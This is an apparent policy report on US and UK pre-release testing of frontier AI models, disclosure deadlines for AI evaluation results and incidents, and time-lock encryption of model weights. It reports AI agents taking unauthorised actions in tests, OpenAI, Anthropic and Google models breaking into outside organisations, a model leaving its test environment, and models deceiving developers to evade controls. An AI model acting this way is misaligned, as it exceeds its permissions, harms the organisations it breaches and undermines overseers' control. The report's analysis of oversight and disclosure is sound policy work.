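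The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official said the administration wanted to review the models and protect US systems before the companies shared the models with America's partners. The official added that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

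This concern has some merit. A tester who learns how a model breaks into a widely used program also learns something about the American systems that use it, and each additional organisation with access could leak the model or the findings. But AISI is a close ally's testing body with a long record of handling such models, and the official gave no example of a leak from it.

Testing in sequence also takes longer than testing at the same time. If each government wanted 30 days, the tests would take 60 days instead of 30. A developer unwilling to delay its launch by another month would have to shorten or skip the British tests.

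The loss could be significant, because a second laboratory may look for different faults. Kommersant cites results that AISI published in August from 122 runs in which AI agents searched for software flaws. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Such results concern a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, whereas the US order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone.

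Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The request therefore did not end all of AISI's early access. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request or because of limits it had already placed on the model.

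On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the restriction, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. A Reuters account of the story, published by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

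### The unpublished framework

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the administration did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

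Officials have good reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. A detailed list of the hacking tasks that make a model dangerous could help an attacker choose what to attempt. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, making its score a poor measure of its real ability. Discussing a new set of 600 chemistry questions, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISSI, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that the models have not seen.

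This reasoning applies to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold, but not to the procedure. An attacker would gain nothing if the government published how a company applies, how long each stage takes, who selects the trusted partners and how a developer can dispute a result.

Critics also complain that secrecy favours incumbents. Companies invited to White House meetings can learn the rules and plan their launches around them, while a new competitor may not know whether its model is likely to be covered. The order partly addresses this by letting any developer ask about a model during development. But a start-up would have to know whom to ask, and might need lawyers and security staff that it doesn't have. Officials might also choose incumbents as trusted partners, which would let them use a rival's model before smaller firms could.

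Nobody outside the process can tell how large these advantages are. A public list of the models reviewed, with the start and end dates of each review, would let outsiders check whether large companies get faster reviews. The list need not reveal test results.

### A waiting period in law

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced on 10 November 2026, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before releasing substantially modified versions. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the terms.

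The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. It would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill covers more dangers than the executive order does. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by failing to finish its review. Sixty days would achieve little if testers spent most of that time waiting for staff or computers. The bill's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether Congress paid for enough testers, as well as on the length of the review period.

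Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. The events of June may be the strongest evidence for a law, because they suggest that without one a developer can face either no review or a sudden ban. A statute could make the government's powers more predictable for developers if it also specified when officials could use export controls instead. By mid-November the bill had gone to House committees but had not become law.

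### Models from other countries

A US review delays only the models whose developers submit to it. The five companies with CAISI agreements include most of the best-known American laboratories. But a Chinese developer can publish an open-weight model without asking the NSA, and Americans can download it the same day. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

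Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This might protect federal data, but it would not keep anyone outside the government, including criminals, from using the models.

Foreign models reduce the benefit of a long delay much more than that of a short one. If open models lag by four months, as Mozilla estimated, a 30-day review ends well before an open equivalent appears, and the government can use that month to learn about a capability that most attackers do not yet have. Review and partner stages that together lasted six months would end after the open equivalent appeared.

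Several governments could agree to recognise one another's tests, which would cover more developers without adding a separate wait in each country. They would have to share models and findings before release, and in September the US government was reluctant to let its companies do this even with Britain.

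## Delayed publication of evaluation results and incidents

In June 2026 the US government suspended Fable 5 after learning of a research report that other laboratories could not check without a copy of it. Developers and testers often hold back this kind of information, even about models that are already on sale. Some of it would help attackers, but much of it would only help customers, rival developers and legislators understand a risk they already face.

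### Delay that protects and delay that hides

Details of an unpatched software flaw are the standard example of information worth delaying, because most users can do nothing about the flaw until the vendor releases a patch.

Hazardous biological details are harder to handle because they can't be patched. If a tester finds that a model corrected a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure, publishing the transcript would also publish the correction. Waiting six months would not make it safer to publish, so the detail may have to stay private permanently.

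A test's answer key is a milder case. It has to stay private only while the test is in use, so that developers do not train models on it.

Other findings, such as the fact that a model left its test environment or that its developer privately rated it as high-risk, are of almost no use to an attacker. Users of Gemini could benefit from knowing that the model broke into three companies in May 2026, even if they did not know how.

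Commey cites work by Shevlane and Dafoe on when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Two of their factors are whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. Both factors also apply to a single finding, so an embargo is easiest to justify when attackers probably lack the knowledge and defenders are using the time to fix something. If attackers would gain nothing from the finding, the embargo mainly protects the developer from embarrassment.

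### Publishing a result in parts

Most findings mix harmless and dangerous information, so a tester can publish the conclusion now, show the method to vetted readers, and release the details later or never. The split might look like this:

| Finding | Public at once | Vetted readers | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Number and severity | Full report, for the vendor | Technical details, once users have patched |
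| Biological test | Whether the model helped, by how much, and what kind of person | Tasks and scoring, for government testers and other laboratories | The model's hazardous answers, never |
| Benchmark | Scores and a few sample questions | All the questions, for auditors | Answer key, once the test is retired |
| Incident | What happened, when, and which model was involved | Logs, for victims and investigators | Weaknesses, once repaired |

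If no vetted readers see the method, the public has to take the tester's word for the conclusion. EFF made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. If several independent laboratories read the method and agree with the conclusion, the public has some reason to believe it without seeing the method. That reason is weaker if the developer picked the readers.

Even a short conclusion can reveal too much. If a tester announces that a popular browser has a serious flaw in a named component, attackers learn where to search, and AI agents have made searching easier. The tester can avoid this by stating precisely how severe the flaw is while describing its location only vaguely. But a statement can also be too vague to be useful. When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to test "high-risk areas", nobody outside the company could have used that phrase to prepare for anything.

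A developer might also be tempted to soften a withheld finding before publishing it. On the first day, it can publish a commitment, a fingerprint of the file that does not reveal its contents, so that readers can later check that the file has not changed.

### The 90-day norm

Software companies and researchers have split information this way for decades, in a practice called coordinated (or responsible) vulnerability disclosure. The finder and the vendor agree on a publication date, and the public notice normally comes out with the patch so that users know to install it. If several products share the faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to each vendor and arrange a common date, because the first patch would otherwise expose the products that still lack one.

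The wait before publication is usually 90 days and can reach 120 with a 30-day extension. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway. The deadline therefore limits the secrecy and gives the vendor a reason to hurry, as the economic model of Arora, Telang and Xu predicts.

The evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software safer is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Landolt and colleagues cite a study by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that it substantially improves software quality. They also cite a model by Choi and colleagues that includes users who never install the update, for whom disclosure only adds danger.

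AI makes the 90-day disclosure delay riskier. Someone else's AI agent may find the same flaw before the patch is released, and attackers can then use AI to turn the patch into an exploit within hours.

Suppose a vendor ships its patch on day 60 and the finder publishes the details on day 90, as agreed. An attacker could have an exploit by day 61. A customer who takes 63 days to install the patch, the average repair time that Landolt and colleagues used, remains exposed until day 123. The vendor and the finder have both followed the norm, but withholding the details between day 60 and day 90 has done little to protect the customer.

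Shortening the deadline solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's planned 30-day deadline for serious flaws in open-source software will leave less time for somebody else to find them, but volunteer maintainers will not work three times as fast to meet a deadline a third as long. Once a patch ships, automatic updates would help more, because they reduce the time before it is installed.

The norm also fits flaws in AI models poorly. A jailbreak may work on models from several developers and may have no complete fix. Even Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did not block every attempt to use the reported technique. If a tester finds a way around an open-weight model's safeguards and waits 90 days before publishing it, the copies that people have already downloaded may still be vulnerable.

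### Legal deadlines for safety reports

AI developers now face legal limits on some of these delays. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on "large developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can therefore withhold these summaries only until launch.

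New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rule. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws require a public report only when a developer deploys a model. They define deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. Sending a model to government testers therefore does not trigger a report. Giving it to a hundred companies so that they can search their own software for flaws probably does, even if the public has to wait for access. If a model stays inside the company, the developer only has to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from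 internal use, by default every three months. If developers keep more of their best models for themselves, as some of their employees expect, the public will learn less about the most capable models than about the weaker ones on sale.

In the European Union, developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to give the regulator, the AI Office, a detailed Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) They can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith, but they must first provide an interim report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. This delay of about three weeks makes little difference for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. But thousands of people could have copies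 of an open-weight model before the regulator receives the full report.

Signatories must also update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They must send the AI Office each update within five business days of its being "confirmed", which the Code defines as approved under the company's own procedures. Slow internal approval would therefore delay the start of the five days, although the Code also calls for updates within a "reasonable" time.

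A signatory may redact the Model Report it gives the regulator only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. In California and New York, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

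### Legal deadlines for incidents

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets numerical deadlines for these reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to an authority | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
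| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No set date |

These deadlines start at different times. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder to gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. They also apply when the developer suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

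The EU sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive sectors. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives these deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for the most urgent cases.

The two state laws cover far fewer incidents than the Code. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent could break into a company and copy its files without triggering a report in either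 state if nobody was hurt.

Even when a developer must report an incident, the public may wait a long time to learn about it. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. If a developer reports an incident to New York in the first week of January 2027, the state's first yearly summary is not due until January 2028, and the summary will not name the company. The penalties are modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and New York can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

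Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may sometimes withhold a bad result, but it takes a legal risk if it assures customers that the danger is low. California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. No contract may stop them from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, but this protection does not cover telling a newspaper.

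### Three incidents in 2026

An outsider needs four dates to judge a delay in reporting an incident: when the incident happened, when the developer found out about it, when the developer told an authority, and when the developer told the public. The first and last dates are the easiest to establish.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August | 3 days; 44 days |
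| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had likely carried it out. OpenAI dates that discovery to 20 July in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their detailed findings on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's early notice contained less detail, but its users could act on it immediately.

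Anthropic disclosed its own incidents two weeks after that notice. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. How well Anthropic behaved depends on when it noticed. If it discovered the April break-in in late July, it published within days, but if it knew in April, it kept quiet for three months. How well Google handled the Gemini break-ins also depends on when it noticed them.

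Under the EU Code, a signatory that learned on 20 July of its model's part in a serious cyber breach would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office, but would not have had to tell the public anything by then. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, and California's definition would probably have excluded all three incidents unless the damage was enormous or the models had deceived their developers in the way the law describes. The deadlines in force in summer 2026 therefore explain little about when the public learned of the incidents.

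### How a result ages

A result can also lose value while researchers prepare it for publication. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, about six months after it ended.

The researchers randomly assigned the trial's 153 participants to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted practical tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

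The models made no significant difference to the main result. In the group with models, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and even this could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

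Those findings were reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they appeared in the same month as Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4.6 and state weapons programmes. The two are consistent, because the trial tested novices rather than state laboratories, but a legislator who read only the trial would have had an outdated picture. If open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones, as Mozilla estimated later in the year, anyone could probably have downloaded a model as good as those in the trial before the paper came out.

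A trial like this takes time to analyze, and rushing it would cause mistakes. The researchers could still publish the main percentages as soon as they had checked them, and the full paper later. They put "Mid-2025" in the title, so a reader who finds the paper in 2027 can see how old the models are, but many safety claims don't include a date.

### Secrecy or prompt publication

The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access. When it exempted incident reports, the Legislature found that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, an attacker who learns which logs investigators are reading can delete the others.

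Another argument for secrecy is that early accounts are often wrong. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face could report a break-in but could not yet have given OpenAI's finding about who was behind it. Developers may also tell a regulator more if they know the report will not appear in the press or in a lawsuit. This is plausible, but it works only if the regulator has the staff to read the reports and act on them.

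One argument for prompt publication is that testing before release can't catch every failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. The paper adds that audits before deployment may miss some incidents, partly because new capabilities can appear afterwards. If so, other developers can learn things from an accident that they couldn't have learned from any test. If Anthropic had known about the April break-ins at the time, a public warning could have led Google to check its own test setup before May and OpenAI to do the same before July.

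Victims and customers also need to know early. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered may have to change its passwords and inform its clients, which it cannot do if only the developer and a regulator know about the incident. Policymakers face a similar problem. The White House issued its order on frontier models on 2 June, more than three months before the public heard about the Gemini break-ins.

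A developer could usually publish the fact of an incident, its date and its rough severity within days. That would be enough to satisfy most of the arguments for publication, while most of the arguments for secrecy concern further details, such as an unfixed weakness or an investigator's methods. Waiting is easier to defend when merely revealing that an incident happened would point attackers to an unfixed weakness. In that case, the developer can give a date for the announcement and let the regulator check the reason for the delay.

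Developers have little incentive to disclose incidents alone, because one that admits to a break-in looks less safe than a rival that had a similar break-in and kept quiet. A shared deadline for disclosure would remove that disadvantage. New York may be the first to set one. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the office that runs the Act may consider further publication requirements, including for information after a critical incident.

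## Time-lock encryption and key custodians

Disclosure deadlines work only if a company or an official acts on time. Encryption can instead build the delay into the file. Anyone can download the encrypted weights, but nobody can run the model until the key becomes available.

A developer can publish encrypted model weights right away and release the key later. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but an ordinary cipher can protect all of it with a 32-byte key, which is far too long to guess. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes the same method for messages in general.

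*Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* suggests using time-lock encryption for sealed auction bids, diaries that stay closed for fifty years, and mortgage payments that a lender can cash one month at a time. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, adds embargoed reports of software flaws. Neither paper mentions AI weights, so applying the technique to them is an inference.

A developer can delay access to the key by requiring a long calculation to recover it or by relying on a custodian to release it on an agreed date.

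### Why a short key does not work

The obvious way for the developer to require a long calculation is to encrypt the file with a deliberately short key and let people find it by trial and error. A 46-bit key has about 70 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million keys a second would need a little over a year, on average, to find the right one.

Rivest and colleagues rejected this method because a thousand computers could split the list and finish in about ten hours. Even on a single machine, one search in a hundred would, by luck, end within about eight days. A time-lock puzzle needs a fixed number of steps that can only be done one after another.

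### The Rivest-Shamir-Wagner puzzle

The puzzle uses remainders. The expression "x mod n" means what is left over after dividing x by n, so 17 mod 5 is 2. The creator makes the puzzle as follows:

1. Choose two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiply them to get n.
2. Decide how many seconds the lock should last (T) and estimate how many squarings the solver can do each second (S). The number of squarings required is t = T × S.
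3. Choose a starting number a and calculate b = a^(2^t) mod n.
4. Add b to the file's key, K, and publish the result, K + b (mod n), together with n, a and t. Erase p and q.

The solver has to find b and subtract it. Squaring a gives a^2, squaring that gives a^4, and so on, so t squarings give a^(2^t). The solver takes the remainder after each squaring to keep the numbers manageable. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a second computer is assumed to hardly help. This assumption is well tested, but Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to do much of the work in parallel.

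The creator can use p and q to take a shortcut, which Corduan (2023) derives from Euler's theorem in *Time-lock puzzles*. Let φ(n) (phi of n) be (p − 1)(q − 1). If a shares no factor with n, a^φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, so repeatedly subtracting φ(n) from the exponent doesn't change the answer. The creator can therefore replace the enormous exponent 2^t with e = 2^t mod φ(n) and compute b as a^e mod n. Finding φ(n) without knowing p and q is as hard as factoring n.

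Small numbers show both routes. Take p = 11 and q = 23, so that n = 253 and φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

(The third is 3 because 16 × 16 = 256, which is 3 more than 253.) The creator instead calculates that 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, and then that 2^144 mod 253 = 71. If K is 100, the creator publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover K.

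The shortcut saves little with ten squarings. If t were 1,000, the solver would have to do all 1,000 squarings, while the creator would only have to calculate 2^56, because 2^1,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220. The creator's exponent stays below 220 however large t becomes.

A real puzzle needs a much larger n, since anyone can factor 253 into 11 × 23. The n in the best-known puzzle of this kind has 616 digits, according to The Register (2019).

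### From squarings to days

A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so a one-year lock for a solver who can do one million squarings a second needs about 31.5 trillion squarings (t). A chip 20 times faster would open the same lock in about 18 days.

The creator could allow for such a chip by making t 20 times larger, but somebody with the original computer would then wait 20 years. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, Grigor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a creator who wants nobody to open a puzzle early must set it for the most powerful solver in the world. The paper proposes letting slower users pay a helper with better hardware, through an automatic contract that pays only if the right answer arrives by a deadline. Slower users would get the key sooner, but the creator would still have to guess how fast the best hardware is.

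The delay in a time-lock puzzle begins only when somebody starts the calculation, and a computer has to keep running until it finishes. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for five years, it will open about 15 years after its creation, or a little sooner if computers have improved. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might suit puzzles that take less than a month, and recommended trusted agents where precise timing is essential.

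Long puzzles also carry the risk of an undetected error, which would corrupt every later squaring. Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* quotes a remedy that Rivest credits to Adi Shamir. The solver picks a small prime c and computes modulo c × n instead of n. Because c is a known prime, the solver can use the creator's shortcut to find the correct result modulo c and check it against the current value, reduced modulo c, at any time. A mismatch reveals the error before it wastes years of work.

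### LCS35

In April 1999, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology celebrated 35 years of its Laboratory for Computer Science by sealing a time capsule. Ron Rivest, a professor there, wrote a puzzle called LCS35 whose solution would open the capsule, and he meant the puzzle to take about 35 years to solve.

*Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule* (Rivest, 1999) contains the forecast Rivest used to set the number of squarings needed to solve the puzzle. He estimated that a computer of the day could do 3,000 squarings a second. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken about 842 years. But he assumed that the solver would switch to a faster machine every year, with speeds rising by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year afterwards. Adding up 35 years of work gave t = 79,685,186,856,218, or about 80 trillion squarings.

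Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished the computation for the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. He used an ordinary desktop processor and GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his running time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years.

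A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after only two months. It ran a new squaring algorithm on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular job. Gwern adds that a chip built only for this calculation might have taken about six days.

The running times imply these average speeds, which also show how long each machine would take to open the one-year lock of 31.5 trillion squarings:

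| Machine | Squarings a second | LCS35 | "One-year" lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 842 years | 333 years |
| Fabrot's desktop processor | About 780,000 | 3 years 3 months | 15 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | About 15 million | 2 months | 24 days |
| Purpose-built chip (hypothetical) | About 154 million | 6 days | 2.4 days |

The FPGA was 20 times faster than Fabrot's processor, and both were working on the puzzle in the same spring. A speed difference this large is therefore a realistic threat to a one-year lock, even if technology doesn't improve during that year.

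Nobody found a way to skip any of the 80 trillion squarings, but Rivest underestimated how fast computers would become at doing them. His program implied about 60,000 squarings a second for 2016, when Fabrot apparently started, and Fabrot's processor was about 13 times faster. Part of the error may lie in Rivest's starting figure, because he timed a Java program, while Fabrot used GMP, a library built for this kind of arithmetic.

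In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest told an audience that his forecast had been "within a factor of two", since the capsule stayed shut for 20 of the planned 35 years. But nearly 17 of those 20 years passed before Fabrot began working on the puzzle. In 2013 Gwern wrongly judged that the slowdown in processor speeds would make the puzzle last far longer than 35 years.

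Rivest then published a successor, CSAIL2019, for a new time capsule. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that it requires 2^56 squarings and that Rivest expected it to take 15 years. That is about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35, with a longer n. To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to average about 152 million squarings a second, roughly the speed of the hypothetical purpose-built chip. Fabrot's processor would need more than 2,900 years. As with LCS35, the puzzle has a fallback date. If nobody has solved it by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the capsule in 2034.

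A puzzle's creator could measure solvers' speed instead of guessing it. Gwern describes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to publish several puzzles that each hide a large cash prize. When somebody claims a prize, the creator learns how fast at least one solver is. The creator would not learn the speed of a state agency with no interest in the money.

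### Factoring and quantum computers

A solver who can factor n can skip the delay, because p and q let the solver calculate φ(n) and use the creator's shortcut. Ordinary computers cannot factor a number of the size used in LCS35 in any practical time, but nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor n with Shor's algorithm, and it would then open a fifty-year puzzle almost as quickly as a one-year puzzle.

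A machine that could solve the puzzle early is a greater risk for a diary locked for fifty years than for weights locked for a year, because there is more time for someone to build one before the planned opening date. A developer that wanted to lock weights for several decades would need a different kind of puzzle.

One candidate uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent lattice-based puzzles but points out that they still rely on a long sequence of calculations. A lattice may therefore prevent someone from skipping the calculations by factoring, but a faster chip would still finish them early.

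Gwern proposes replacing factoring with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking number. The solver hashes a starting value, hashes the result, and repeats this perhaps trillions of times. The creator must do the same amount of work but can split it among several computers. For a one-year lock, the creator could run twelve computers for a month, each with its own starting value, and then encrypt each starting value after the first with the final result of the previous chain. The solver would have to finish each chain to learn where the next began, and would need twelve months on a computer of the same speed.

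### One trustee or several

A custodian works to the calendar, so faster hardware makes no difference. The simplest arrangement uses a single trustee, such as a notary.

In 2010, WikiLeaks published a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file" that thousands of people downloaded. Observers generally assumed that the organisation had left the key with supporters, who would release it if something happened to its founder, Julian Assange. Gwern points out that any supporter with the key can leak it at any time, and that if only one has it, that person can lose it or refuse to hand it over.

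Splitting the key among several trustees reduces both risks. In a threshold scheme, the creator chooses how many trustees must cooperate to recover the key. If two out of three must cooperate, the creator can hide the key in a straight line on a graph. With a key of 100, the line might be y = 100 + 30x. The first trustee gets its height at x = 1, which is 130, the second gets 160, and the third 190. Any two points fix the line and reveal its height at x = 0, which is the key. With only one point, the line could have any slope, so the trustee learns nothing useful. (Real schemes do this with remainders, and use curves for higher thresholds.)

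If each trustee has a 10% chance of disappearing before the release date, a key held by a single trustee has a 10% chance of being lost. With five trustees, any three of whom can recover the key, the chance falls to just under 1%. The same figures apply to early release if each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt. But these figures assume that the trustees fail independently. One court order covering all five, or one break-in at a cloud provider they all use, would remove much of the benefit.

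A higher threshold also makes the file harder to open early, but more likely to stay shut if trustees are missing. If four out of five must agree, opening it early would take four corrupt trustees, but it could not be opened at all if two were missing.

Trustees don't have to store anything for the creator. In a design by Rivest and colleagues, each trustee publishes a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour, and will encrypt a piece of the creator's key so that only a chosen future secret can unlock it. Anyone can work out a trustee's old secrets from its latest one, so a person who misses the release can still open the file later.

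### tlock

Gailly and colleagues built a working system on a similar idea using the League of Entropy, an existing network of companies, universities and foundations that jointly publish random numbers at fixed intervals, called rounds. In each round, the members' computers together produce a digital signature on the round's number, using a secret key that no member holds in full. Calculating the signature requires the key, but anyone can check that the signature is valid.

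In tlock, the signature is also a decryption key. The creator picks a release time, works out which round will occur then, and encrypts the file's key using the network's public key and that round number. This takes a fraction of a second and does not involve the network. When the round arrives, enough members sign its number, and anyone can use the published signature to open every file locked to that round.

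When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the network had 23 computers in several parts of the world, and 13 of them had to cooperate to produce a signature. It issued one every 30 seconds and had not missed any since August 2020. A later version called quicknet issues one every three seconds.

The release date is only as reliable as the League's members. drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the documentation for the League's software, warns that enough malicious members could calculate future signatures and decrypt files early. They could do this in secret, and it would expose every file locked to a later round. Quicknet began with 18 organisations running 22 computers, so a conspiracy might need fewer organisations than the number of computers suggests. A large quantum computer could also break the scheme.

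The League could also shut down. According to drand's *What is Timelock Encryption?*, its members would then delete their keys, and files locked to later rounds would stay shut unless their creators had kept another copy of the key. The League has already voted to replace one network, fastnet, with quicknet. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* reports that the League decided to cut fastnet from 21 computers to 14 and lower the threshold from 11 to 8 before switching it off. Someone who locks a file for several years should therefore plan for the network to be replaced during that time.

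The network has no record of which files depend on it, so it cannot keep one dangerous file locked without withholding the round's signature from everyone. Gailly and colleagues stress that even the person who encrypted a file cannot prevent its decryption after the release time.

They also outline a more flexible version, in which the network signs a statement of conditions instead of a round number, and only when the conditions are true. Their example combines a date with a minimum amount of money in a fund. A developer could in principle use the condition "after 1 June, and the testing laboratory has given its approval". The network's members would then have to check whether the laboratory had approved, which is a heavier responsibility than signing a number every few seconds.

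### A lock tied to one chip

Sayadi and colleagues call ordinary puzzles "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps but not the time each step takes. In July 2026 they proposed tying every step to one particular chip.

Small manufacturing variations make chips of the same design respond differently to the same input. A circuit that uses these differences to identify a chip is called a physical unclonable function (PUF). Each response takes a fixed amount of time, which a faster external computer cannot shorten.

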